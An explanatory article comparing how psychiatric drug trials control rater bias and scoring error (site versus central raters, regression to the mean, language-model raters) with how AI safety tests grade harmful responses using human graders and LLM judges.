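# What psychiatric drug trials learned about rating patients, and what it means for grading AI harm

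## How psychiatric trials and AI safety tests score what they measure

Depression, anxiety disorders and schizophrenia have no blood test or scan that a drug trial could use as its outcome, so a clinician interviews the patient, scores each symptom on a list, and adds up the scores. Researchers judge the drug by comparing how far the totals fall in patients who take it and in patients who take a placebo, an inactive copy. The clinicians may be lenient, hopeful, or under pressure to enroll enough patients, and the people who run trials have developed methods to keep this from biasing the scores.

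Developers of AI models now rely on a similar kind of judgment. Before releasing a model, they send it dangerous requests and count how often it gives a harmful answer. Sometimes a human grader decides which answers are harmful, either by labeling each one as harmful or safe or by scoring how harmful it is. Increasingly, developers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. How much AI grading can borrow from psychiatry depends on how each kind of score is produced.

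### One patient, eight weeks

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on clinical investigation of medicinal products in the treatment of depression* (2025) describes the typical antidepressant trial as randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled and parallel-group. Chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo, neither the patients nor the staff who assess them know who got which, and the two groups run side by side. *Agomelatine as adjunctive therapy with SSRIs or SNRIs for major depressive disorder* (Ju, Ou and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind in six Chinese hospitals. Its protocol sets out a timetable, which is used here for an imaginary patient.

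A thirty-year-old woman has taken sertraline, a common antidepressant, for a month without feeling better. A site rater, a clinician who interviews and scores patients at the trial clinic, gives her 19 on the Hamilton depression scale. The trial takes patients who score at least 17, the entry threshold, or who did so two weeks earlier and have hardly improved since. Within five days, a computer-generated sequence assigns her to either agomelatine, the drug being tested, or an identical-looking placebo, and she keeps taking sertraline as well. The rater scores her at the start of treatment, called baseline, and at the end of weeks 2, 4 and 8.

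Her week-8 total counts toward the main result. If her score has halved, she is classed as a responder, and at 7 or below she is in remission. Ju and colleagues planned to enroll enough patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap between the groups, which they considered the smallest clinically important difference. Three points is a small difference on this scale, and the clinicians who scored the patients had also recruited them.

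### The scales

Max Hamilton published his depression scale in 1960, with hospital inpatients in mind. The form reprinted as *Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HDRS)* (2011) has 17 items, nine of them scored 0 to 4 and eight scored 0 to 2, for a maximum of 52. Its commentary gives 20 as the usual minimum for entering a trial, a little above the threshold Ju and colleagues used. The first item is depressed mood, and each score has an anchor, a short description of what earns it. In paraphrase:

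- 0: no depressed mood
- 1: the patient mentions it only when asked
- 2: the patient brings it up unprompted
- 3: it shows in the face, posture or voice, or in a tendency to weep
- 4: the patient expresses almost nothing else, in words or in manner

Even a scale this old has more than one version. Agitation runs from 0 to 4 on that form, but from 0 to 2 in the version that *Resilience and Attachment in Patients with Major Depressive Disorder and Bipolar Disorder* describes.

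The other common depression scale, the *Montgomery and Asberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS)*, has ten items scored 0 to 6, so totals run from 0 to 60. Montgomery and Åsberg (1979) wrote anchor descriptions for scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6 and left the odd numbers for patients who fall in between. For reported sadness, a 4 means pervasive gloom that still responds to events, and a 6 means misery that does not let up.

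Hamilton's anxiety scale leaves more to the rater's judgment. The *Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale (HAM-A)* (2011) lists 14 groups of symptoms, each scored from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 56. Every item uses the same one-word anchors, such as "mild" and "severe", and the scale has no standard questions for the rater to ask.

The usual scale for schizophrenia is the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), which has 30 items, each scored from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme). Raters use what the patient says, their own observations during the interview, and reports from relatives or carers. Opler, Yavorsky and Daniel (2017) set out the rules for using the scale. The most important is that raters in doubt should give the highest score whose criteria the patient fully meets. A patient who nearly qualifies for a 4 but lacks one required element gets a 3. Without such a rule, two careful clinicians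 can score the same answers differently.

### Three ways the score goes wrong

Baseline score inflation means scoring patients higher at entry than their symptoms warrant, often because admission depends on a high score. For example, a patient whose symptoms merit a 15 is scored 18 and enters a trial with a threshold of 17. *Innovations in Clinical Research Design and Conduct in Psychiatry* (Marks, Thanaseelan and Pae, 2009) says raters may do this on purpose or without noticing. After admission, nobody has a reason to inflate the score, so the next rating is 15 and the trial records three points of improvement in a patient who has not changed.

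Inflation of this kind raises the placebo response, which is the average improvement recorded in patients given placebo, whatever its cause. It also fills the trial with patients who have milder illness and so less room to improve. Because it happens before randomization, it should affect both groups about equally and cannot by itself make a useless drug look good. Marks and colleagues describe two ways around the problem. Some trials of quetiapine and aripiprazole used the Hamilton scale to admit patients and the MADRS to measure the outcome, so that inflating the admission score would not change the outcome score. Other designs hide the moment of randomization. Many trials apply the entry threshold more than once. For example, *Serial Ketamine Infusions as Adjunctive Therapy to Inpatient Care for Depression* required a MADRS score of at least 20 at screening and again 40 minutes before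 the first infusion.

Expectation bias is a shift in scores caused by what the rater expects to find rather than what the rater observes. For example, a rater might notice a patient's dry mouth, guess that she is on the real drug, and interpret an ambiguous answer as improvement, all without being aware of the bias. *Inter-rater reliability of Hamilton depression rating scale using video-recorded interviews* points out that older antidepressants cause dry mouth, so a formally blinded rater may still have a good idea who is taking what. The visit number can have the same effect, since most people expect a patient to be better in week 8 than in week 1.

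Rater drift is a change over time in how a rater, or a group of raters, applies the same scale. For example, a rater might score a patient's tearfulness 3 in January but give the same degree of tearfulness a 2 in September. Drift does not have to run in one direction. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* describes a study of essay marking in which researchers deliberately created drift by telling one marker to grow harsher day by day, another to grow more lenient, and a third to change severity every day. The first two patterns would show up as a trend, while the third looks much like noise.

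In a drug trial, all three problems can make scores fall among patients on placebo, and so can real recovery. The size of the placebo response is therefore little help in identifying the cause, and a remedy for one problem may not fix the others.

### Four remedies, often sold as one

Trials train and certify raters before they rate the first patient. West, Daniel and colleagues (2014), a committee whose members mostly worked for companies that train raters or run trials, found no accepted standard for this and proposed a minimum. Raters should learn the purpose and scoring rules of the scale, have someone assess their interviewing, and score at least one recorded interview in close agreement with colleagues or an expert panel. The committee allowed the required level of agreement to be set afterwards, so it is hard to know how much skill a certificate from any given trial shows. Opler and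 colleagues, who also work for rating companies, add that scoring a video does not show whether a rater can get the information out of a patient. Some trials test this by hiring actors to play patients.

Recalibration during a trial brings raters back into agreement with a reference standard, usually the scores that experts have agreed on for a recorded interview. Traditionally, raters meet partway through the study, score a new recording, and get extra training if their scores differ too much from the experts'. Some trials also use software to look for contradictions, such as a PANSS form with extreme grandiosity but no delusions. West and colleagues raise the question of what to do with the scores a rater submitted before failing the mid-study test, but leave the answer to each sponsor.

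The third remedy is to have central raters score patients remotely, by telephone or, increasingly, by video. Sharp, Kobak and Osman (2011), in *The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis*, write that a trial with 30 sites might need 60 to 75 site raters, while eight to ten central raters could do the same work. The smaller group is easier to train and keep consistent, and its members don't have to recruit patients for a site.

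Blinding, the fourth, means withholding information that could bias the score. A rater can be blind to the treatment and still know the visit number or the entry threshold. Blinding is also separate from whether the rater works on site. The agomelatine trial used on-site raters who did not know the treatment, but they had recruited the patients themselves, so they almost certainly knew which visit they were rating. In *Comparative effectiveness research trial for antidepressant incomplete and non-responders*, patients and their clinicians knew the treatment, so the investigators had outside raters who did not know it do the MADRS ratings after baseline.

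Central rating, as Sharp and colleagues describe it, combines several changes: there are fewer raters, they are trained more strictly, they work away from the clinic, they don't know which visit they are scoring or what the trial's entry rules are, and a different one rates the patient each week. (Two of the three authors worked at MedAvante, a company that supplied central raters.) Each change has its own rationale, but when a trial adopts them all at once and its scores change, nobody can tell which one was responsible.

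### One answer, one label

An AI safety test has fewer steps. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model will help someone make a chemical weapon. A tester asks the model for a fictional scene in which a chemist explains the process to an apprentice. The model writes one that is vague about quantities but names some of the materials.

The rubric, the written rules for labelling an AI's answer, serves the same purpose as the anchors on a psychiatric scale. Graders may use it to label the answer harmful or safe, or to score from 1 to 5 how much practical help the answer gives. A human grader reads the exchange and applies the rubric. An LLM judge receives the prompt, the answer and the rubric as text and returns a label, which can depend on how the developer worded the judge's instructions.

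The tester repeats this over several hundred prompts. The share of answers labelled harmful is the harmful-response rate, or the attack success rate when the prompts are attacks. The developer compares this rate with its own limit and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or train it further. If the limit is 5% and the grader labels 27 of 500 answers harmful, the rate is 5.4% and the model is over the limit. If the grader had labelled three borderline answers among those 27 as not harmful, the rate would have been 4.8% and the model would have passed.

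### Measuring agreement

Both fields check their graders by having two or more of them score the same material. For scores on a scale the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Totals vary partly because patients differ and partly because raters disagree or make mistakes. The ICC is the share that comes from the patients:

ICC = variance between patients ÷ (variance between patients + variance from raters and error)

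Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between patients, expressed here as the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). If those differences contribute a variance of 36 and raters and error contribute 9, the ICC is 36 ÷ 45, or 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The ICC depends on the patients as well as the raters. Suppose the same raters work on a trial whose entry threshold admits only people of similar severity, and the variance between patients falls to 9. The ICC then drops to 0.5, even though the raters are doing their job as well as before.

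For labels such as harmful and safe, the usual choice is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would arise by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders read 100 answers and each labels ten harmful, but only five answers get that label from both. They agree on 90 of the 100 answers. Two graders who each assigned ten harmful labels at random would agree on about 82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Most answers in a safety test are usually safe, so raw agreement makes the graders look more consistent than they are, and kappa is more informative.

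West and colleagues list both statistics among those a trial could report, but neither measures whether the raters are right. Two clinicians who both add three points to get patients into a trial will agree closely. Some versions of the ICC don't even fall when one rater scores every patient three points higher than another.

### How far the comparison goes

| Drug trial | AI safety test | Where the match is loose |
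|---|---|---|
| Patient | Response | A patient changes between ratings; a saved response does not |
| Visit | Model version | The same patient comes back; a new version is a different system answering the same prompts |
| Treatment arm | Model identity | Chance assigns the treatment; testers choose the models |
| Entry threshold | Release threshold | Pressure pushes entry scores up and harm scores down |

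The last row shows the same kind of incentive in both fields, but it pushes scores in opposite directions. A clinic that wants to enrol patients gains from high scores at the start of a trial, while a developer that wants to release a model gains from low harm scores at the end of a test. In AI grading, the incentive's effects would therefore show up as harm scores that are too low.

The comparison is weakest in the first row, because a psychiatric interview is itself part of the measurement. On Hamilton's depressed-mood item, the difference between a 1 and a 2 is whether the patient raised the subject unprompted, so a rater who opens by asking about sadness partly determines the score. Being interviewed may also help the patient. Sharp and colleagues list the therapeutic effect of repeatedly seeing the same clinician among the things that can distort a trial. A second rater also cannot repeat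 an earlier interview.

A recording lets an outside rater correct only some of the site rater's mistakes. *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* (Targum and Catania, 2019) describes trials in which site raters recorded their MADRS interviews and outside raters scored the audio without knowing the visit, the site or the first score. The outside rater can correct a misapplied anchor but cannot ask a question the site rater skipped, and has to score apparent sadness without seeing the patient's face.

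A saved AI transcript stays the same however often it is scored. A developer can give one answer to fifty graders, give it to the same LLM judge under two sets of instructions, or remove the model's name and have it scored again a year later, all more cheaply than any drug trial could. This advantage applies only to the scoring. Most models can answer the same prompt differently on a second try. In tests where an attacker talks with the model over many turns and adapts each message to the last reply, the transcript also depends on the attacker, much as a psychiatric interview depends on the interviewer.

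## The same patients scored by site raters and by central raters

To check whether site raters score too high, companies that work on trials have had someone else rate the same patients and compared the totals. The second rater either interviews the patient again, by video or telephone, or scores a recording of the site rater's interview. More recently, companies have also used computers and language models for the second rating. The gaps between the two totals have been large at the start of a trial when patients were interviewed again, but small when the same interview was rescored. Part of the large gap would appear even if every rater were honest and competent.

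### Two interviews, two totals

*Site versus centralized raters in a clinical depression trial* (Kobak, Leuchter and colleagues, 2010) reports on a two-center trial. At baseline, a week later and at the end of the trial, a site rater and a central rater each interviewed every patient, the central rater by video. Neither knew the other's score. Patients needed a score above 17 from the site rater on the 17-item Hamilton depression scale to enter the trial. Central raters scored 35% of those who entered below 17.

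Site raters recorded an average improvement of 7.52 points among patients on placebo, while central raters recorded 3.18. That difference is larger than the three-point drug effect that Ju and colleagues designed their agomelatine trial to detect. Of the placebo patients, 28% were responders by the site raters' scores and 14% by the central raters' scores. Site raters gave significantly higher scores than central raters at baseline and a week later, but not at the end.

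A trial of an experimental drug for generalized anxiety disorder, sponsored by the company Sepracor, gave a similar result. Site raters at 45 clinics admitted patients who scored at least 20 on Hamilton's anxiety scale at both screening and baseline. Central raters, who knew neither the visit number nor the entry rules, phoned the same patients at baseline and at week 6. They scored 63 of the 122 placebo patients (52%) below the threshold at baseline. The average baseline score was 24.0 from the site raters and 19.8 from the central raters. At week 6 the averages were 14.6 and 14.0. The average improvement on placebo was 9.3 points in the site raters' scores and 5.9 in the central raters' scores.

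Baseline score inflation would produce this pattern, with site scores too high while admission depends on them and about right afterwards. MedAvante, which sold central rating, employed Kobak and three of the investigators who compared the raters in the anxiety trial. Its interest in the result is a reason to check the conclusions drawn from the numbers, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

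### What selection does without any bias

Even if nobody in the anxiety trial inflated a score, every rating would still contain some luck. The patient may have slept badly the night before, or the rater may have picked the higher of two anchors on three doubtful items. A patient whose true score is 19 gets in if luck adds two points and stays out if it subtracts two, so the admitted group contains more people whose scores were raised by luck than lowered by it. A second rater doesn't share that luck, so the group's average falls.

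Statisticians call this regression to the mean. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when investigators remeasure only people they selected by a baseline value. Both conditions hold when a central rater sees only the patients a site rater has let into the trial.

The size of the fall depends on the whole pool of people the clinics screened, including those they rejected. If both raters would give that pool the same average and the same spread, then for the admitted patients:

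second rater's average = pool average + correlation × (first rater's average − pool average)

If a pool of patients has an average score of 20 and a standard deviation of 6, about two thirds of them score between 14 and 26, and a cutoff of 20 on the first rater's score admits the top half. The top half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the middle, so the first rater's average for the admitted patients is 20 + 4.8, or 24.8. If the two raters' scores correlate at 0.75 across the pool, the second rater's average for the same patients is 20 + 0.75 × 4.8, or 23.6, which is 1.2 points lower even though neither rater is biased. With a correlation of 0.5, the second average is 22.4 and the gap is 2.4 points, compared with an observed gap of 4.2.

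Under the same assumptions, 23% of admitted patients would fall below the cutoff on the second rating if the two ratings had a correlation of 0.75, and 33% would if the correlation were 0.5. Kobak and colleagues found 35% in depression, barely more than the 33%, although their cutoff may have been at a different point in the patient pool.

So selection might explain roughly 30% to 60% of the gap in the anxiety trial. But the pool average of 20 is a guess, because the published comparison covers only admitted patients. A lower average would make the fall larger. The third row below assumes a pool average of 15.6, a standard deviation of 6.7 and a correlation of 0.5. About a quarter of the people screened would then qualify.

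| | Site average | Central average | Gap | Below 20 centrally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool average 20, correlation 0.75 | 24.8 | 23.6 | 1.2 | 23% |
| Pool average 20, correlation 0.5 | 24.8 | 22.4 | 2.4 | 33% |
| Pool average 15.6, correlation 0.5 | 24.0 | 19.8 | 4.2 | 51% |
| Anxiety trial, as observed | 24.0 | 19.8 | 4.2 | 52% |

The numbers in the third row were chosen only because they fit the result, so the row shows only that honest raters could have produced it. There is reason to doubt that they did, because a correlation of 0.5 is poor for trained raters and the trial required patients to reach the threshold twice, so a single lucky score mattered less.

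Kobak and colleagues also looked only at the patients whom both raters considered eligible, and found no significant difference between the scores. In the corresponding group of the anxiety trial, site raters recorded 8.3 points of placebo improvement and central raters a little under 8. Two unbiased raters would also agree on average in such a group, because chance raises both scores alike when both have to clear the cutoff. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the gap between raters came from admitting ineligible patients. The same selection effect makes the two scores differ most in patients who cleared only the site rater's cutoff. In those patients, site raters recorded 10.3 points of placebo improvement and central raters 4.6, but unbiased raters would have differed in the same direction.

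This problem also affects comparisons between trials. *Comparing Baseline MADRS Distributions by Inclusionary Scale Use in Major Depression Studies* (Kott, zu Eulenburg and colleagues, 2026) pooled 7,034 baseline MADRS scores from 20 depression trials. Fourteen trials used the MADRS to decide who could enter, and six used the Hamilton scale. After an adjustment for how strict each cutoff was, baseline MADRS scores were 2.6 points higher in the trials that used the MADRS for entry.

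Kott and colleagues interpret this as inflation. However, a MADRS cutoff selects patients whose MADRS scores are high partly by chance, and a Hamilton cutoff does the same with Hamilton scores. If the screened patients averaged 25 on the MADRS and the two scales correlated at 0.75, selection alone would produce a gap of about 2.3 points. Marks and colleagues describe a workaround, which is to admit patients on one scale and measure the outcome on another. This makes sense under either explanation, because it keeps much of the inflation and much of the chance error out of the outcome scale's baseline.

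Regression to the mean may also account for part of the placebo response. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*, a meta-analysis, found that patients in trials with higher baseline anxiety improved more on both paroxetine and placebo. Paroxetine's advantage over placebo did not depend significantly on baseline anxiety. The meta-analysis describes the larger improvements as consistent with regression to the mean, though inflated baseline scores would produce much the same pattern.

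Scores for the rejected patients would help show whether accepted patients scored too high by chance or because raters inflated their scores. Chance errors lower some scores and raise others, so a second rater should find that some rejected patients met the cutoff. Inflation only moves patients up over the cutoff, which leaves too few scores just below it and too many just above.

### What could account for the rest

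If selection doesn't explain the whole gap in the anxiety trial, the rest must have a cause that was present at baseline and mostly gone by week 6. This counts against the telephone as a simple explanation. A phone rater can't see a patient fidget or turn pale and might score lower as a result, but would do so at both visits. Phone raters scoring everyone a fixed percentage lower wouldn't explain it either. The central average was about 82% of the site average at baseline, and the same percentage at week 6 would have given a central average of 12, not the actual 14.0.

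The order of the interviews is a more plausible explanation. At baseline the central rater always phoned after the site rater had finished, while at week 6 the investigators varied the order. A patient who has just spent half an hour describing her worries may describe them more briefly the second time, and a rater who hears less will probably give a lower score. Interview style could also matter. A site rater who hopes to enroll a patient may keep asking about each symptom until the patient reports something, and may have less reason to do so at week 6. That would inflate the baseline score even if the rater applied every anchor correctly.

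Patients may also want to get into the trial, and they may know the entry rules even when the central rater doesn't. If they exaggerate their symptoms to both raters, both baseline scores would rise with no gap between them, so comparing the raters can miss the exaggeration entirely.

A week after baseline in the depression trial, the site raters were still scoring patients higher than the central raters were. The simplest accounts of inflation and luck don't explain this, because the patients were already enrolled and nobody had selected them again on the new score. Perhaps site raters are reluctant to depart from their earlier scores. A clinician who gave a patient 20 last Monday may not want to give her 14 this Monday, when she looks and sounds the same. Or the site raters may have tended to score higher throughout, with an expectation of improvement lowering their scores by the end.

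### Scoring the site rater's own interview

If outside raters score a recording of the site rater's interview and their scores differ from the site rater's, they are interpreting the same answers differently. With a second live interview, the scores could also differ because the conversation changed.

In the five depression trials that Targum and Catania analyzed, the differences between site and central scores were small. At screening, site raters averaged 31.9 on the MADRS and the raters who listened to the recordings averaged 31.0. At baseline the averages were 31.1 and 30.8, and at the end 19.0 and 19.2. Across all 3,736 pairs of scores the ICC was 0.947, and fewer than 7% of pairs differed by more than six points.

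So the large gaps seem to depend on having two separate interviews. If site raters mostly inflated scores by writing down a 4 when the patient's answer warranted a 3, the listeners should have caught it. But if leading questions or a patient's exaggeration inflated the answers during the interview, a listener would score those answers as heard. A less troubling possibility is that site raters took more care because they knew someone would check the recording. Targum and Catania, who worked for the company that sold the service, suggest that recording had this effect.

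Targum and Catania also found that the direction of the difference depended on how ill the patient was. Site raters' scores averaged 2.75 points higher than the listeners' when the site raters gave 40 or more, and 0.84 points lower when they gave between 10 and 19. They suggest that a live interview may convey some clinical nuance that a recording loses. But they grouped the patients by the site rater's score, and grouping by one noisy score always produces some of this pattern. With a correlation of about 0.95 between the two sets of scores, this effect alone would produce differences of about half a point in each direction for scores in the mid-thirties and mid-teens. The observed differences in those bands were somewhat larger, at just over 0.8 points.

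The schizophrenia trial EMERGENT-1 is a clearer case. It tested KarXT (xanomeline and trospium) in adults hospitalized with acute psychosis. *Site-independent confirmation of primary site-based PANSS ratings in a schizophrenia trial* (Targum, Murphy and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores of 27 site raters with those of three physicians who worked from audio recordings of the same PANSS interviews. The physicians did not know the site, visit, treatment or side effects. The 561 pairs of total scores had an ICC of 0.775. About 55% of pairs were within five points of each other and 81% within ten.

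That agreement is slightly overstated. Four of the 30 items, such as blunted affect and mannerisms, require the rater to see the patient, so the investigators copied the site rater's scores for them into the outside rater's total.

Here too, the outside raters scored lower than the site raters on the sickest patients and higher on the mildest. Among patients the site raters scored at 100 or more, the site raters' average was 105.8 and the outside raters' was 100.9. Among those they scored at 80 or less, the site raters' average was 67.5 and the outside raters' was 74.0. A straight-line prediction from the trial's overall averages, spreads and ICC gives outside-rater averages of about 101 and 73 for the two groups. Grouping patients by the site rater's score therefore explains nearly all of the pattern. If the investigators had grouped them by the outside rater's score instead, the pattern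 should have reversed.

The treatment results point in a different direction from Kobak's. In the 148 patients with both ratings at both ends of the trial, the changes were:

| | KarXT | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site raters | −18.1 | −5.3 | 12.8 |
| Outside raters | −15.1 | −8.1 | 7.0 |

The outside raters recorded a larger placebo response than the site raters, and a drug effect 45% smaller. The larger placebo response counts against Targum and colleagues' suggestion that outside raters use a narrower range of scores, because a narrower range would shrink changes from baseline in both groups. Averaged over all 148 patients, both sets of raters recorded the same improvement, 11.5 points, but they differed on how much each group had improved.

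Site raters could see the patients, and may have noticed real improvement that a recording does not convey. They could also see side effects, which were more common on KarXT, and may have guessed who was taking it. The central raters found a significant drug effect without that information, so guessing is unlikely to account for the whole effect. Targum and colleagues go further and conclude that their ratings mitigate any concern about unblinding. But the effect shrank by almost half with these better-blinded raters, which is roughly what one would expect if site raters had partly guessed the treatment. Karuna Therapeutics, which developed KarXT, and the rating company Signant Health paid for the analysis and employed three of its four authors.

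### A computer that asks the questions

A computer interviewer has no incentive to help a clinic fill its trial places. Sachs, DeBonis and colleagues (2015), in *Is a computer simulated rater good enough*, tested one that gives patients a version of the Hamilton depression interview. It chooses each follow-up question based on the last answer, then matches the answers to an anchor. In a 16-week placebo-controlled trial, 737 patients had 3,180 pairs of interviews, with one interview in each pair done by the computer and the other by a site rater.

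At the start of treatment, the site raters and the computer both gave an average score of 29.3. By week 16, the site raters averaged 13.2 and the computer 15.1. Equal averages at baseline don't rule out inflation by the site raters. If the computer generally scores patients about two points higher than clinicians do, equal scores would mean that the clinicians were scoring about two points higher than usual. That shift is in the same direction as the one Kobak and colleagues found, but less than half the size. Some of it could be due to selecting patients whose clinician scores happened to be high at the time, and some could be due to clinicians seeing more improvement by the end than their patients reported. Sachs and colleagues, who worked for the company Bracket, do not give the trial's entry rule, so it is hard to say how much.

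The ICC between clinicians and the computer was 0.60 at baseline and 0.82 at week 16. Much of the rise probably occurred because patients' scores varied more by the end. An entry threshold lowers the ICC, so 0.60 among the admitted patients suggests a higher correlation in the whole pool. If central raters agree with site raters about as well as this computer agreed with clinicians, a correlation of 0.5 is too low for the anxiety trial, and selection alone probably does not explain that trial's full 4.2 points. This is only suggestive, because the two trials used different scales for different illnesses.

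Some trials have used a computer to check site raters rather than replace them. *A randomized, double-blind, duloxetine-referenced study comparing efficacy and tolerability* (Mahableshwarkar, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of the antidepressant vortioxetine in which patients completed a computerized MADRS at every visit where a site rater scored them. Patients on placebo still improved by 12.8 points on the site raters' scores, so such a check does not guarantee a small placebo response.

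### Language models as outside raters

A language model can score transcripts cheaply enough to cover every interview in a trial, and it is under no pressure to enroll patients. Several studies have found that models rank patients by severity roughly correctly. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores*, a model scored interviews with people at risk of psychosis on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, a general measure of psychiatric symptoms. Its scores had a correlation of 0.58 and an ICC of 0.73 with the true totals. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, ChatGPT-4o reached an ICC of 0.97 on the Hamilton depression scale, close to the 0.99 of expert raters. That test used interviews with ten simulated patients, whose symptoms were probably clearer than those of real patients.

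A model can rank patients correctly and still fail to detect inflation by site raters. If it gives everyone three points too many, site raters who inflate by three points will appear accurate. *ADAPTS* (2026) tested models on depression and anxiety interviews from two datasets and found that they ranked patients well but made a persistent error in the level of the scores. Adding explicit clinical scoring conventions to the instructions brought the scores closer to the clinicians'.

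*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) is the largest demonstration of the problem. It combined 11 openly available models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 raters, each of which scored the same 189 interviews. The reference was the patients' own answers to the PHQ-8, a standard depression questionnaire. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, compared with 10.5% for stable differences between patients.

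Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, were almost equally good at ranking patients. But where 30 out of every 100 people met the questionnaire's threshold for depression, a typical Qwen rater flagged 24 and a typical Mistral rater flagged 80. If a sponsor used these models to check site raters who were exactly right, the site raters would seem to be admitting too many people according to Qwen and turning away most of the eligible ones according to Mistral. The share of people flagged also changed by a median of 21 percentage points when Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A stood for the most frequent symptoms instead of the least frequent.

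Lin calibrated each rater on 40 interviews with known questionnaire scores, resetting the rater's cutoff so that it flagged about the right share of people. Accuracy on the other interviews rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two raters disagreed about a person fell from 40% to 20%. The remaining disagreement was about which people to flag, and using 80 labeled interviews instead of 40 did not reduce it. In a drug trial, if a rater always scores too high or too low by the same amount, the error cancels out of the change from baseline, but it can still put a patient on the wrong side of an entry threshold.

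Even a well-calibrated model could disagree with site raters for reasons unrelated to enrollment. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared ten models with 108 early-career clinicians on three simulated interviews. Clinicians tended to infer symptoms that the expert panel did not find, while models more often answered that they could not assess an item. These clinicians had no trial to enroll patients in, so a model scoring a real trial's patients lower than the site rater did is not alone evidence that the rater inflated scores to enroll them.

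Companies that serve the trial industry have begun testing models on real trial interviews. In *From Clinician Training to Scale-Specific Conventions*, DeBonis, Newton and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o score 50 recorded MADRS interviews from screening visits. The site raters' scores averaged 14.2 and the model's averaged 15.8. Inflation by site raters would produce the opposite pattern. But the sample is a weak test, because raters have most reason to add points when a patient is near a trial's cutoff. Depression trials usually set that cutoff well above 14.2, so few of these patients can have been near it.

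A model that agrees well with experts overall may still be poor at finding individual bad ratings. Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues (2026), in *The MADRS Pipeline*, trained a model on MADRS interviews from a collection of 1,602, in which human reviewers had listened to the recordings and scored them again. On interviews it had not seen, the model's totals had a rank correlation of 0.867 with the reviewers' and were off by about three points on average. The researchers, who work at the trial-services company Clario, then tried to identify the site ratings that reviewers had marked as faulty. A typical test set contained 30 faulty ratings and 275 sound ones:

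| Compared the site rater's scores with | Faulty ratings caught | Sound ratings wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers' scores | 24 of 30 | 12 of 275 |
| The model's scores | 8 of 30 | 36 of 275 |

The comparison somewhat favors the human reviewers, because they decided which ratings were faulty from the differences between their own scores and the site rater's. Even so, a model that is typically off by three points will have trouble spotting a clinician who has added three points to a score. Averaging over hundreds of patients would reduce the random part of the model's error and might reveal a trial-wide shift of that size. That would work only if the model's errors did not change with severity, since patients are sicker at baseline than at the end.

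*Using Large Language Models for Endpoint Oversight*, by Kolar, Pinheiro and colleagues, describes a model that scored people above and below a trial's entry threshold. Most of the team worked for the drug developer MindMed, which had recorded more than 1,500 Hamilton anxiety interviews by central raters in a trial of MM120, a form of LSD. The model's totals differed from the central raters' by 1.57 points on average, with a correlation of 0.98. Using the model's scores for entry would have admitted 21 people the trial had turned away and excluded 7 it had accepted.

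More rejected people became eligible than accepted people became ineligible, the opposite of what one would expect if the central raters had been pushing doubtful cases over the cutoff. But Kolar and colleagues had trained the model on scores from the same trial. Testing it on interviews held back from training guarded against memorization, though not against the model learning habits that all the raters shared. If those raters had all scored a point too high, the model would probably have done the same.

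## Whether better rating made drug trials more likely to find an effect

In the depression trial that Kobak and colleagues described, central raters recorded less than half the placebo response that site raters did. Companies that sell central rating count this in its favor, but a smaller placebo response helps show that a drug beats placebo only if the drug group's recorded improvement doesn't shrink along with it. In theory, more reliable rating should make a working drug's effect easier to detect. The trial results are mixed, and most of the comparisons were too small, or changed too many things at once, to test the theory properly.

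### What random error costs

Researchers usually express a drug's effect as a standardized effect size. This is the average difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of patients' results. Random rating error pushes some scores up and others down. Over many patients it leaves the average difference alone but widens the spread, so the standardized effect shrinks:

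observed effect = true effect × √reliability

The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to one over the square of the effect, and therefore to one over the reliability. For an 80% chance of detecting the drug at the usual 5% significance level, the formula is roughly:

patients per group = 15.7 ÷ (true effect² × reliability)

Suppose a drug improves depression scores by three points more than placebo does, and patients' real improvements have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The true effect size is 3 ÷ 7.5, or 0.4 standard deviations.

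| Reliability of the outcome | Observed effect | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 109 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 196 |

Perkins, Wyatt and Bartko (2000) modeled this relationship in *Penny-wise and pound-foolish*, along with the money sponsors could save by needing fewer patients. They also pointed out that every extra patient is another person exposed to the risks of a study.

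The formula uses the reliability of the outcome, which is usually the change from baseline. A change is harder to measure reliably than a single score because it contains the errors of two ratings, while much of the real difference between patients is present at both visits and cancels out. Suppose each rating has a reliability of 0.8, and scores at the two visits are equally spread and correlate at 0.4. The reliability of the change is then (0.8 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67, and the trial needs 147 patients per group rather than 123.

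Sponsors gain more from better rating when the original rating was worse. With 123 patients per group, raising the outcome's reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise the chance of detecting the drug's effect from 80% to about 85%. Raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise that chance from about 60% to 85%. By one count, only 4.5% of antidepressant trials report how well their raters agreed, so it is hard to know which starting point is more typical.

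### Why a smaller placebo response may not help

Baseline score inflation affects a trial differently from random error because it shifts scores in one direction. Suppose site raters add three points to every patient's score at entry and score accurately afterwards. Patients on the drug actually improve by 10 points and patients on placebo by 7, so the site raters record improvements of 13 and 10. Central raters who add nothing record 10 and 7. The placebo response is 30% smaller with central raters, but the drug's advantage is three points either way, so the trial is no more likely to detect it.

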